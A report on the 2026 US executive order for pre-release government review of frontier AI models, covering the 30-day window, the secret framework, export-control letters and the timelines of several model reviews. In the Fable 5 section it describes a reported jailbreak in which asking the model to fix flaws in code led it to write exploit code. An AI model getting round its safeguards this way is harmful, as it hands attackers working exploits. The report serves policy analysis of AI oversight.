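# Government Review of Frontier AI Models Before Release: Can It Be Done in Two Weeks?

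## Where the proposal for a two-week review came from

In a government review of frontier AI models, federal agencies examine the most capable AI systems before their developers release them. In the United States, the practice began as voluntary testing by an office of the Commerce Department, under agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic. In 2026 the White House set a maximum length for the review and gave the national security agencies a leading part in it. A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model that matches or exceeds the most capable models of its time, so an older model stops being one as better models appear. General release is the point at which any ordinary customer can use the model. Some developers now first offer a limited preview to a small set of approved customers.

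President Donald Trump set out the review in Executive Order 14409, which he signed on June 2, 2026. Participation is formally voluntary, and the government may have a model for up to 30 days. An earlier draft had allowed up to 90 days, and some companies wanted about 14. The argument over the time limit ran through May and into June.

Five federal bodies have a part in the review:

- The National Security Agency (NSA) is the military's electronic intelligence agency, and its director decides which models are capable enough at hacking to fall under the order.
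- The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), part of the Department of Homeland Security, protects civilian government networks and helps the operators of critical infrastructure.
- The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a Commerce Department office known until June 2025 as the US AI Safety Institute, tests AI models under voluntary agreements with developers.
- The Office of the National Cyber Director, in the White House, coordinates cybersecurity policy across the agencies.
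- The Office of Science and Technology Policy, also in the White House, advises the president on science and technology.

Agencies disagreed over who should lead the review. *Tech billionaires convinced Trump to back off an AI executive order* (Kahn, 2026) relayed a Washington Post account of a heated dispute in which the Commerce Department wanted to keep its lead in testing and the intelligence agencies wanted to take it over. Commerce's CAISI already had agreements with the developers, but its experts did not necessarily have access to classified information or the advanced hacking skills found in parts of the security establishment. The signed order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), assigns the design of the review to the Treasury, the NSA and CISA, and gives Commerce a consulting role.

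### Claude Mythos Preview

For more than a year, the Trump administration had worked to remove constraints on AI. On his first day back in office, Trump rescinded President Biden's AI order, which had asked developers to carry out safety evaluations. Fifteen months later, Axios reported in *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* that the White House was preparing to become a gatekeeper for the most powerful new models.

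The change followed an announcement on April 7, 2026, by Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models. *Project Glasswing* (2026) described a new model, Claude Mythos Preview, that could find and exploit software flaws better than all but the most skilled people. Within a few weeks it had found thousands of previously unknown vulnerabilities, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One was a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, that let an attacker crash any machine running it just by connecting to it. Another was in a line of video software that automated testing tools had run five million times without detecting the flaw. According to the company, the model found nearly all of these vulnerabilities without human steering.

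Anthropic said it did not plan to make Mythos Preview generally available. It gave the model to a group of large firms, including Apple, Microsoft and JPMorganChase, and to more than 40 other organizations that build or maintain critical software, so they could look for and fix flaws in their own systems.

These were Anthropic's claims about its own product, and some observers dismissed its decision to withhold the model as publicity. But outside testing supported the claims. *Kicking the Tires* (Ball and Frazier, 2026), an article for the legal site Lawfare, cites the UK government's AI Security Institute, which found that Mythos could carry out a 32-step attack on a corporate network with some reliability. The same work would take people about 20 hours. Kahn reported that by late May, tests by OpenAI and the British institute had shown OpenAI's GPT-5.5 to be almost level with Mythos.

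The government wanted models early because a model that can hack is useful to both attackers and defenders. Attackers can use the flaws it finds to break into software, and maintainers can repair them, so whoever has the model first gains an advantage. If defenders get it some weeks before everyone else, they can patch flaws before attackers have the same tool. Early access therefore has two purposes, to measure what a model can do and to give defenders a head start, and these may take different amounts of time.

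John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell University, was unconvinced by the second purpose. Quoted in Insurance Journal's *Trump Takes Hands-Off Approach to AI Cybersecurity in New Order* (2026), he compared early access to security researchers' custom of telling a vendor about a flaw before the software comes out. A vendor can act on such a report directly, but Thickstun could not see what the government proposed to do with a whole model 30 days early.

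In the meantime the White House dealt with Mythos case by case. Kahn described press reports that it had blocked Anthropic from giving the model to more companies, while OpenAI expanded its own preview of GPT-5.5 without the same scrutiny. An order with a fixed review period would at least have treated both developers alike.

### From 90 days to 30

By early May the White House had briefed executives from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI on its plans. Officials who spoke to The New York Times named the NSA, the National Cyber Director's office and the country's intelligence chief as possible overseers. Tom's Hardware reported in *Trump administration considers mandatory pre-release vetting of AI models* that the government would have seen models early but could not have blocked them.

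The draft that came out of these talks leaked, and Gizmodo published it in full in *Here’s the Executive Order on AI That Gave Trump Cold Feet*. It let developers give the government access to a model for up to 90 days before they planned to release it to "other trusted partners", such as companies that run critical infrastructure. Much of the press coverage left out the trusted partners and described the period as running up to public launch. The leaked text was voluntary throughout, and one clause ruled out reading it as authority for a mandatory license, but some coverage made it sound stricter. ITPro, in *Trump wants AI models 90 days before they go public*, wrote that developers could be "forced" to hand over their models, and The Record, in *White House unveils pared-back AI executive order*, later called the 90 days "mandated".

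The 14-day figure was first reported on May 21, when Gold and Holmes cited two unnamed sources in the CNN report *White House postpones executive order on AI*. The sources said that some of the AI companies in the talks preferred a shorter period, "such as 14 days". They did not say which companies, and the wording suggests an example more than a firm demand. ITPro repeated the figure and credited CNN. The Record wrote that industry leaders had "reportedly" pressed for it, and the lobbying firm BGR, in a note to clients, attributed it to "some industry officials". These later mentions may all go back to the same two people. The figure was never a rule or part of any published draft.

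Trump was to sign the 90-day version on the afternoon of May 21. The White House canceled the ceremony about three hours before it was due to start, when some of the invited executives were already flying in. Trump told reporters that he "didn't like certain aspects of it" and did not want to do anything to get in the way of the American lead over China.

David Sacks, a venture capitalist who had been Trump's adviser on AI and cryptocurrency until March, had argued against the order in a call with the president. Most accounts put the call on Thursday morning, while Gizmodo, following Politico, put it on Wednesday night. Elon Musk and Mark Zuckerberg, whose companies also build advanced models, made similar calls. Sacks feared that companies would come to treat a voluntary review as a license they had to wait for, and that a later administration could easily make it compulsory. He also argued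 that any federal review might slow American developers and help China. Earlier in the week, according to press reports, he had indicated that he would not oppose the plan.

The industry was divided. Anthropic and OpenAI had both indicated that they favored voluntary vetting. Inside the government, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent reportedly belonged to a faction that wanted the order signed. In *AI Governance by Phone Call*, Frazier and Rozenshtein (2026) conceded part of Sacks's argument: 90 days is a real disadvantage in a fast race, and a company that takes part ships later than one that does not. They thought the order was worth the delay. They argued that without it, the government would still get access to models, but through back channels and on terms that changed from case to case, and that after a serious attack it would write worse rules in a hurry.

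Others on the right thought the draft was too weak. That same week Steve Bannon, a former adviser to Trump, and more than 60 other Trump supporters signed an open letter, organized by the conservative group Humans First, urging the president to have powerful models tested and approved before release. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the dangers of AI, then published a poll in which 87% of Republican voters wanted the government to be able to block models that threaten national security. Kevin Hassett, the director of the National Economic Council, had suggested a system like the Food and Drug Administration's for approving medicines, and the White House chief of staff, Susie Wiles, publicly rebuked him for it.

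Trump signed a revised order in private on June 2. A source told Axios for *Trump dodges AI rules for now with latest executive order* that Sacks had secured both the shorter window and the voluntary framework, against people who wanted a mandatory review. But the review was already voluntary in the leaked draft, which also had the clause against licensing in the same words, so if Sacks won those points, he did so before the signing collapsed. BGR compared the two texts and found only two notable differences: 90 days had become 30, and the Secretary of Commerce had joined the list of officials to consult. Sean Cooksey, a BGR director and former counsel to Vice President JD Vance, judged that Sacks had won a delay but lost the larger fight, because Trump had signed "practically the same document".

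Sacks disagreed, writing in a post the same day that companies could now comply "without delaying new model releases" (MLex, *White House advisor Sacks calls 30-day review period 'game changer'*, 2026). That can be true only if developers already keep a finished model in house for about a month before giving it to anyone outside, so that the government can run its tests alongside the company's own. If that were normal practice, it is hard to see why some companies had asked for 14 days. His claim became harder to defend in August, when officials encouraged companies to submit models as close to public release as possible, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). Submitting a model later leaves less of the company's own work for the review to overlap with.

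The cut also drew criticism from people more concerned with defense than delay. The Foundation for American Innovation, in *America's Defenders Need an AI Fast Lane*, called the signed order a step forward but questioned whether the government was doing enough to keep up with the models.

The proposed review period has stayed at 30 days since then. Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy*, reported that the large developers agreed in August to a non-public framework for carrying out the order. Unnamed sources told Axios that the framework sets a 30-day review period. The administration had still not published the text on October 13, when Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, discussed what remained unknown about it.

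No official or company appears to have proposed two weeks on the record, before or after the order. The nearest signed suggestion came on May 5 from Dean Ball, who had advised the White House on AI, and Kevin Frazier, who directs a law program at the University of Texas. They suggested that developers might agree to CAISI testing "two or three weeks" before general release, but neither spoke for the government or a developer. On the day the order was signed, OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) asked for evaluations within a "defined statutory timeline" but gave no number. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* called for the government to have authority to block or deter dangerous deployments.

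### What "workable" can mean

People who ask whether a two-week review is workable may be asking any of three things.

One question is whether testers can learn enough in two weeks. The Congressional Research Service, which briefs members of Congress, warned in *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) that the order's 30-day review might be too short to identify potential risks. Two weeks is less than half that time. More staff would help only up to a point, because some tests may take longer than two weeks.

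Another question is whether the agency can meet the deadline. A ten-day test is of little use if the testers cannot start it for three weeks. Frazier and Rozenshtein doubted that CAISI had the resources to test every model that might be waiting, noting that developers had recently released six models in three months. In June, Ball noted more bluntly in Hyperdimensional's *What Should Be Done* that officials had fired a new head of CAISI within days of hiring him, and that much of the staff had reportedly been under a stop-work order for a good part of the time since Mythos.

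The last question is whether developers can bear the wait. Ball argued that a developer recovers much of a model's training cost in the few months before rivals catch up, so each week of delay shortens that period. He was about to join OpenAI when he wrote this, though he wrote it in his own name.

A review can pass on one of these counts and fail on another, as OpenAI's proposal shows. It would make evaluation compulsory for the most capable models once CAISI has the staff and expertise, but if CAISI then missed its deadline, the developer could release the model without penalty. Developers would know in advance the longest they could have to wait, but the public could not be sure that a model's evaluation was finished before its general release.

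## How the current US review works, step by step

The published rules for the review take up less than a page in Section 3 of Executive Order 14409. The section gave the agencies in charge 60 days to produce a classified process for measuring how well AI models can hack, and a voluntary framework under which developers could submit their models. The White House says the agencies finished the framework on time but has not published it. Outsiders know about the review only from the order, people who attended a White House meeting in August, and a lawsuit.

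On paper, a developer asks whether its model is covered, and the Director of the NSA decides. If the model is covered, the government gets access to it, the developer and the government choose some trusted partners to use it early, and the developer then releases it.

### Deciding whether a model is covered

Under section 3(a) of the order, as printed in the Federal Register, the NSA Director decides which models are covered, in consultation with the National Cyber Director, the president's science adviser, the head of CISA and, where appropriate, others from the Department of War (the administration's name for the Department of Defense). The decision is based on a model's "advanced cyber capabilities", so a model that was dangerous only because it could help someone make a biological weapon would not be covered.

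The threshold is classified. Agencies may share their assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate", so a developer may learn the threshold but has no right to know it. The law firm Jenner & Block noted in *New AI Executive Order* that the order does not explain how the benchmark will work, and that it could mark a move away from the government's earlier thresholds, which were based on the computing power used in training. A developer can calculate that computing power months ahead, but it has to ask whether its model meets a secret threshold for ability.

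Section 3(b) lets developers ask about models still "under development", but it names no office to apply to and sets no time limit for the answer. The 30 days apply to models that are already covered, so the time spent deciding coverage would be added to any review, however short. Somebody also has to run the benchmark on the model before the Director can decide whether it is covered, yet the order provides for government access only to covered models. Perhaps the agencies test an early version, or CAISI does so under its existing agreements, since the text would allow either.

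The August framework seems to define covered models differently. People briefed on it told Axios that a covered model is closed-source (the developer does not let others download it), has state-of-the-art capabilities and presents national security risks. This definition is broader than the order's because a national security risk need not involve hacking, but narrower because it leaves out open models, which the order does not exempt. The sources did not explain how the definition fits with the NSA's threshold, and said the framework does not clearly define "state-of-the-art" or "national security risk".

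A month later, companies were still unsure which models counted as new frontier models. One source told Axios that the government's definition amounted to telling developers they would know a new frontier model when they were making one. That may be enough for OpenAI or Anthropic, whose next large model will obviously be among the most capable. A company slightly behind them has to guess whether to set aside a month for the review in its release plan.

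### The 30 days

The order lets developers give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before the date on which they plan to give it to "other trusted partners". The word "other" implies that the government is the first trusted partner and that selected organizations come next. The clause doesn't mention ordinary customers. As with the leaked draft, much of the press took this to mean a period before public release. O'Brien wrote in *Trump signs executive order*, an Associated Press report, that the government could vet systems for up to a month "before their public release". Forlini (2026) described it in much the same way two months later in *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*, although Just Security's *AI ‘Regulation’ in the Chokepoint State* had corrected this reading soon after the signing.

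Suppose a developer plans to give a model to its partners on September 1 and to the public on October 1. Under the order, the government could have the model from August 2, which is 30 days before the partners get it and 60 days before the public does. If the developer skips the partner stage, the order provides no date to count back from. Reports of the August framework mention a 30-day "pre-release" period but do not specify which release. A 14-day limit worded the same way would have the same problem.

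The review period is also counted backward from a date in the developer's plans. The order doesn't specify an event that starts the clock, such as testers first having a working copy of the model. If the copy arrives broken, or the developer replaces it with an improved version in the second week, no published rule determines whether the days already used still count.

"Up to" sets a maximum but no minimum, so a developer could offer the model for three days and still be within the text. The clause covers access and does not mention testing or approval, so the government does not have to do anything in particular with the time. Just Security pointed out that the order does not specify the purpose of the 30 days or whether the government's access ends after them.

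The order does not require the government to make a decision at this stage, so there is no deadline for one. It also sets no default rule for what happens if the period ends without a decision. A developer could still release its model on day 31, since nothing in the order prevented it from doing so on day one. But a developer that preferred to wait for a clear answer could not use the order to force one, because Section 5 contains the usual statement that the order creates no rights enforceable against the government. Section 5 also makes the whole order subject to available funding, so an agency without enough testers would not violate the order by being slow.

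The order leaves the conditions of access to the framework. Sources told Axios that submitted models would be kept in high-security environments with detailed logs of who used them, and that employees "would be limited from accessing models" during the review. Nolan took this to mean that the developer's own staff would have restricted use of their model while the government examined it. If she is right, a review would disrupt developers' work as well as delay releases, because they now use their unreleased models internally. Sacks's claim that the review need not hold up releases also depends on the company being able to keep using the model in the meantime. The phrase could also mean a milder restriction, such as a short list of people with access, which is normal security practice.

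Sources also said that officials from various parts of the administration, rather than one office, would carry out the review. In September companies still did not know who would review their models or how to approach the government. A deadline is hard to enforce if nobody in particular is responsible for the review.

### Trusted partners and release

Developers are to "collaborate with the Federal Government to select trusted partners", who get early access to covered models to strengthen the security of critical infrastructure. The order sets no criteria for choosing partners, no limit on their number, and no rule for cases where the developer wants a partner that the government does not. Another section lists rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities among the operators that agencies should help to get such tools. According to Just Security, the law firm A&O Shearman advised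 companies to approach the agencies "proactively" to improve their chances of selection.

The lawsuit has produced some evidence of how the selection works in practice, because the government had to list the records it was withholding. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026) reports that the list includes 28 messages to AI developers, dated from June 25 to September 17, that identify partners cleared to use a covered model before release. The messages are 27 emails and a letter from the Commerce Department. The government said it withheld them because the partners came from confidential customer lists submitted to the National Cyber Director's office. So it appears that a developer submits a list of customers and the government replies with the names it has cleared. This process is closer to approval than to collaboration, and it began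 more than a month before the framework was finished.

It is unclear whether foreign governments can be partners. The European Union declined to comment for Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026), and the United Kingdom did not respond. Conner still listed it as an open question in October. The answer affects British testing in particular, because the UK's AI Security Institute also examines American models before release.

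The order does not limit how long the partner stage can last. Just Security argued that early access could continue indefinitely, and that a developer and the government might agree never to offer a model to the public. General release is not a step in the order's process, and formally the developer alone decides when it happens. But this summer, OpenAI held back the general release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request and waited for the government to agree.

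### The unpublished framework

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google commented on a draft of the framework before the August deadline. On August 3 a White House official told Axios that the document was complete and that the administration was talking to "many more" companies than those three (*White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors*, 2026). The next day, staff from Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic and some smaller companies came to the White House, according to Forlini. However, one of Nolan's sources said that only a handful attended the discussion of the framework itself. According to *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026), developers of open models were largely left out.

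Even the companies at the meeting may not have a copy of the final text. Axios reported in September that officials did not let them scan or photograph it, so they have had to rely on memory. They had marked up an earlier draft, but it may differ from the final version in details that matter for planning a release.

The government has changed its explanation for the secrecy. In August the White House official said of the framework only that being unclassified "doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone", and did not claim that it was classified. Chris McGuire, of the Council on Foreign Relations, called the decision "baffling" and objected to secret, voluntary rules for such an important technology.

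Protect Democracy, a nonprofit group, requested the framework on August 7 under the Freedom of Information Act, the law that gives the public access to federal records, and sued on September 1. *Complaint* (2026) argued that the matter was urgent because officials apply the framework to each new model, and developers release models every few weeks or months. By the time an ordinary lawsuit ended, officials would have completed several reviews under rules that nobody outside could check. The group asked for the procedures, the terms of participation, the names of the participants and the legal authority, but not the classified thresholds.

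In September, the Office of Science and Technology Policy released the first records, 132 pages with nearly everything blacked out (Marcus, 2026, *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*). The group then narrowed its request, and the two sides reached what The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* described as an agreement. But on October 30, the National Cyber Director's office withheld all 30 records it had found, 60 pages in total.

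The list of those records describes the framework as a seven-page Word document called "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models", dated July 31. The government cited three exemptions for it, covering national security, information protected by a separate law (here a 2015 law on sharing cybersecurity information), and internal deliberations and advice. In its letter, the government warned that disclosure could do "grave damage to national security". The national security exemption applies only to properly classified information, so citing it is hard to reconcile with what the White House official said in August. Either the official was wrong, or someone classified all or part of the document later.

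The government pointed to a draft executive order for the legal authority behind the framework, but withheld that document too. The draft is dated May 24, three days after the canceled signing, and includes discussion with the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel.

Bot Mutiny is a small outlet, but it worked from the government's own letter, which Protect Democracy had posted. As of November 6, it had found no court ruling on the exemptions, and no copy of the framework had surfaced. Everything reported about the framework's contents still comes from unnamed people describing a document they were not allowed to copy.

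### How an is-informed letter works

The order gives the government no power to stop a release. That power, so far as it exists, comes from export control law, which the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security administers. The bureau usually controls a product by publishing a rule that applies to every exporter. It can act faster by sending an is-informed letter to tell one company that it now needs a license to export a named item. The company must comply once it receives the letter. *License to model* (2026), an analysis by the law firm HSF Kramer, noted that the bureau had sent Nvidia such letters about products going to China as recently as last year.

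On June 12, ten days after Trump signed the order, Commerce told Anthropic that it needed a license to give any foreign person, anywhere in the world, access to its new models Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The requirement covered foreigners inside the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees. As Tech Policy Press' *Did the US government just set an AI export precedent* explained, Anthropic could not reliably sort its users by nationality, so it turned both models off for everyone, including Americans.

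That effect depended on what Anthropic could do technically at the time. A developer that had already checked its users' citizenship could have kept serving Americans. Anthropic has since changed its privacy policy so that it can collect nationality data, which HSF Kramer interpreted as preparation for such orders.

The letter relied on two legal provisions, according to another law firm's analysis, Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026):

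- The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets Commerce place interim controls on emerging or foundational technologies that are essential to national security.
- Section 744.22(b) of the export regulations lets the bureau require a license when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach the military intelligence services of certain countries, including China and Russia.

Mayer Brown accepted that the models' reported capabilities gave some factual basis for using the second provision. But the provision is about particular countries, and the firm knew of no precedent for using it to require a license for every foreigner.

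A bigger difficulty is that Anthropic was not sending its models anywhere. With hosted access, a customer sends a prompt, the model runs on servers the developer controls, and only the answer goes back. To apply export law, the government has to show both that the law controls the model and that letting a person use the model counts as an export.

The law covers "technology", which it defines as information necessary to develop, produce or use some other item. Mayer Brown observed that the letter never identifies that item. A January 2025 rule had controlled only model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), and the Trump administration had already decided not to enforce it.

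On the second point, the bureau's past advice goes against it. In opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, it treated remote use of software in the cloud as outside the export rules, as long as no technology or source code was transferred. Businesses have relied on those opinions for years, and the bureau still has them on its website. Congress is also considering the Remote Access Security Act, which would give the bureau power over remote access. Mayer Brown read this as a sign that the bureau lacks that power now. I would be cautious about reading much into the bill, since legislators sometimes write one just to confirm a power that an agency already claims.

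The courts have not resolved any of this. A Harvard Law Review blog essay called it unsettled whether a developer "exports" anything by answering a foreigner's prompt. Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer with employees in Canada, sued to overturn the letter, arguing that Commerce had exceeded its authority. Commerce lifted the controls on June 30, so the court may have little left to decide. Dean Ball thinks the most important legal questions concern free speech. In a post quoted in the blogger thezvi's *The Once And Future Fable #5*, he asked what facts would best show that making, distributing and using a frontier model is protected expression, and who other than the developers could bring such a case.

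Anthropic chose to negotiate. Other developers with a model ready to sell have good reason to do the same, because a lawsuit would probably take longer than the review. So the letters can work even if a court would eventually find them unlawful.

### Whether this amounts to licensing

A license is government permission to do something that would be unlawful without it. Section 3(c) of the order provides that the section does not authorize any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". Critics reply that developers now need permission in practice.

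Adam Conner argued in Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* that the administration's steps, taken together, let it determine what standards a model must meet, who gets it early and when the public can have it. He conceded that no single step created a license. His main evidence is the sequence of events in June and July. Commerce forced Anthropic's models off the market, and two weeks later OpenAI agreed to limit GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called the restriction "bad news", and the company opened the model to everyone only after the administration agreed.

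Anthropic had also shown the government its model before release and worked with officials to reduce the risks, according to HSF Kramer, but still received the letter. Taking part in a review therefore does not protect a developer from later export controls. Staying out may be even riskier. The framework relies on companies wanting to be in the government's "good graces", according to a source familiar with the talks quoted in Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026).

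People who otherwise disagree about AI regulation have made similar complaints. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, told Nolan that the administration was heading for something "far more arbitrary and burdensome" than Biden's policy. Saif Khan, who advised the Biden administration on technology, called the current administration's approach an "opaque, almost vibes-based system", in remarks to Politico that PYMNTS repeated. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe models, but called this the worst version of a license because it was arbitrary and came after release.

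Conner worried most about favoritism. He wrote that an administration using secret criteria could give one political party's national committee early access to a model before an election and refuse it to the other party's. He offered no evidence that anything like this had happened. He also acknowledged that the action against Mythos might have been legitimate and that another administration might have done the same.

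The administration responds that the review is voluntary and that the order expressly rules out a license. On October 1, National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross warned against overregulating AI and called for closer work with industry (Starks, 2026, *National cyber director*). The administration's response has some merit. The order has no penalty for developers that stay out, and the framework reportedly exempts open models and leaves out many less advanced companies, which a general licensing system would be unlikely to do. Developers may also have their own reasons to join. Just Security argued that large developers gain government backing and an advantage over smaller rivals.

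Section 3(c) limits only what Section 3 can authorize, and Commerce imposed the export controls under a different law, so Conner overstated the legal case in calling them a stark contradiction of the order's promise. But this also means that the promise gives developers little protection, because the administration can fully comply with it and still stop a release by letter before, during or after the 30 days.

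### The September accord

On September 29, Trump and a group of AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments. An executive order issued the same day told federal agencies to use "Super Intelligence" as their term for AI in general, as the law firm Arnold & Porter explained in *What's In A Name?* (2026), so the accord's name does not limit it to future, superhuman systems.

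The first dates for carrying out the accord came in December. Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026) that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by December 31. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due by January 31, 2027. The reported commitments concern how companies supervise themselves, and none sets a period for government review.

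## How long the reviews of 2026 took

The government has not published a start or end date for any review. The available dates come from developers' announcements, their system cards (the safety reports published with new models), and people who talked to reporters. These sources usually give the dates when a restriction began and when customers got the model, but rarely the day government testers first had a working copy or the day they finished.

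The table lists the main models released since Trump signed the order on June 2. The day count begins with the government's restriction or the start of the limited preview, except for Astra, where it begins on the day OpenAI announced its own delay.

| Model and developer | First government access | Restriction or request | Clearance | General release | Days elapsed | Known changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
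| Claude Fable 5 (Anthropic) | Before June 9; exact date unknown | Export controls, June 12 | Controls lifted June 30 | June 9; restored July 1 | 18 to clearance, 19 to return | New filter against the reported bypass |
| Claude Mythos 5 (Anthropic) | Unknown | Export controls, June 12 | Partial June 26, full June 30 | None; approved partners only | 14 to partial approval, 18 to lifting | None reported |
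| GPT-5.6 (OpenAI) | About May 26, as a "preview" | Request by June 24; limited preview from June 26 | Go-ahead reported July 7 | July 9 | 13 from preview to release | Fixes for bypasses; other changes not described |
| GPT-6 Astra (OpenAI) | Unknown | None known; OpenAI announced its own delay August 7 | None announced; Altman confirmed a review September 2 | From September 4 | 28 | Stronger refusals, more monitoring, limits on hacking features |
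| Muse Wonder (Meta) | Unknown | None known | Unknown | Introduced October 12 | Unknown | Unknown |
| Gemini 4 Argon (Google) | Unknown | None known | Unknown | Safety account published October 13 | Unknown | Unknown |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (Anthropic) | Unknown | None known | Unknown | November 9 | Unknown | Unknown |
| GPT-6.2 Astra (OpenAI) | Unknown | None known | Unknown | November | Unknown | Unknown |

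### Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on Tuesday, June 9. They are the same underlying model with different safeguards. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and went to the general public. Mythos 5 had fewer and went only to a small number of Project Glasswing partners for defensive security work.

The US government had already tested Fable's safeguards by then. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the government, the British institute, private firms and Anthropic's own staff spent thousands of hours in total attacking the safeguards in the weeks before launch. None had found a universal jailbreak, a technique that gets past a model's safeguards across a wide range of dangerous requests. Anthropic did not give a start date for the government's testing.

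An official told Axios, in remarks that Transformer quoted, that the administration had tried and failed to get Anthropic to pause the release. The government then learned that researchers at Amazon had reported a narrower way around the safeguards. According to Anthropic, the method amounted to asking Fable to read a particular body of code and fix its flaws. Fable identified several vulnerabilities and wrote code showing how to exploit one of them.

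The Commerce Department's letter reached Anthropic at 5:21 p.m. on Friday, June 12. Anthropic said the letter gave no details of the security concern and that the government had offered only verbal evidence of a jailbreak. The company switched both models off that day.

Commerce lifted the controls 18 days later. At least four kinds of work took place in that time. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes most of that work but does not date the steps.

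Anthropic first had to establish what Amazon had found. It ran the same tasks on other models and reported that every one it tried could produce the same exploit demonstration, including Haiku 4.5, one of its small models. That suggests the jailbreak gave attackers little they could not get elsewhere. Anthropic was testing in its own defense, but other researchers could check the result because several of the models were sold to the public.

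The company then trained a new classifier, a small AI system that detects and blocks dangerous requests. It stops Amazon's technique in more than 99% of cases and passes the request to an older model, Opus 4.8, but it also interrupts harmless coding work more often.

CAISI tested the safeguards before and after this change. Anthropic says CAISI's researchers agreed that both versions were "extraordinarily strong". If so, the test results alone cannot explain why the models stayed offline for 18 days, because CAISI also praised the safeguards that were in place when Commerce acted.

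Anthropic and the government spent part of the time negotiating future commitments. A letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick reportedly recorded Anthropic's agreement to look for security risks, work with the government on later releases and report malicious activity, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AISN #76*. Anthropic also promised to give officials earlier access to models that advance the frontier in areas relevant to national security, and to provide technical staff and computing power for their tests. These promises may speed up the next review, but they weren't needed to decide whether Fable was safe.

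The agencies also had to agree among themselves. Lutnick wrote that the government had worked with the company to "analyze and approve Fable 5 to ensure alignment across the US Government". The official who spoke to Axios in June had said that the model had to stay locked down until the government's own national security apparatus was "hardened", which could happen within a few weeks. By that account, the length of the restriction depended partly on how fast the government could improve its defenses.

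The government approved Mythos 5 for a set of US organizations on June 26, exactly two weeks after the letter. Fable returned on July 1, the day after Commerce lifted the controls. Mythos 5 returned first with fewer safeguards, but it had a small number of known users, while Fable was open to users worldwide.

The public dates don't show how much of the 18 days went to testing, repairs and talks, some of which probably overlapped. They do show that Anthropic built a fix for a narrow jailbreak, and CAISI tested it, in less than three weeks. A broader flaw could take much longer to fix and test.

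Politics may also have affected how long the review took. Transformer pointed out that the government already had a bad relationship with Anthropic, which made it hard to tell a safety decision from an attempt to hurt the company. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's Fable model is back*, thought officials were making up the rules as they went. If either was right, another developer whose model had the same flaw might have waited a much shorter or longer time.

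### GPT-5.6

OpenAI's GPT-5.6 is a family of three models, of which Sol is the most capable. The government asked OpenAI beforehand to limit the release, so the company never had to withdraw a product customers were already using.

The government first saw GPT-5.6 around May 26. When the limited preview began on June 26, Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026) reported that OpenAI had been "previewing" the model with the government for the past month, including at meetings between Altman and the White House in early June. "Previewing" could mean that testers had a working copy or only that officials saw demonstrations. The dates of the private testing are clearer, because OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) records that four outside firms got access on June 3 and tested the safeguards for more than a month.

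On Wednesday, June 24, Altman told staff that OpenAI would release the model to a small group of partners because the government had asked it to, according to The Information. The request came from the National Cyber Director's office and the Office of Science and Technology Policy. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* called it the first time the government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before launch. Altman also spoke to Lutnick the same day. A source said Lutnick wanted to be sure every relevant part of the government had tested and approved the model.

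After about a month of previews, the government was still coordinating its review, and the Commerce Secretary was checking whether every agency had had its turn.

The preview opened two days later to about 20 companies. OpenAI had expected that it might have to stagger the release, but it had not expected the government to approve each customer. OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) said only that the company had "shared" the partners' participation with the government. In *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model* (Roytburg and Nolan, 2026), the company said that it sent names and the government gave feedback. The government later withheld partner clearances from Protect Democracy, and the earliest of these is dated June 25, the day before the preview, which fits OpenAI's description.

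The next 13 days included both government testing and OpenAI's own work. CAISI ran the additional tests, and OpenAI sent technical experts to stay in Washington and answer questions, a source told Axios. OpenAI also planned to have human testers attack the safeguards for two more weeks before the general launch. Altman had told staff that he hoped to release the model a "couple of weeks later", and the release came within about a day of that target.

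It is therefore hard to say how much delay the government caused. If OpenAI would have waited for its human testers anyway, the review added little delay. If it would have launched on June 26 and continued testing afterward, as it does with other models, the review delayed the launch by 13 days. OpenAI said when it announced the preview that it had limited access at the government's request, which favors the second explanation, but it never published its original planned launch date.

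Senior officials took part until the end. On the day of the release, Altman described a "collaborative back and forth" with Lutnick and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, and said that OpenAI had made "many changes" during the talks. Smillie (2026), in *Altman says OpenAI made ‘many changes’ during talks with U.S*, noted that Altman did not describe the changes. They could have involved the model, its safeguards or the terms of its release.

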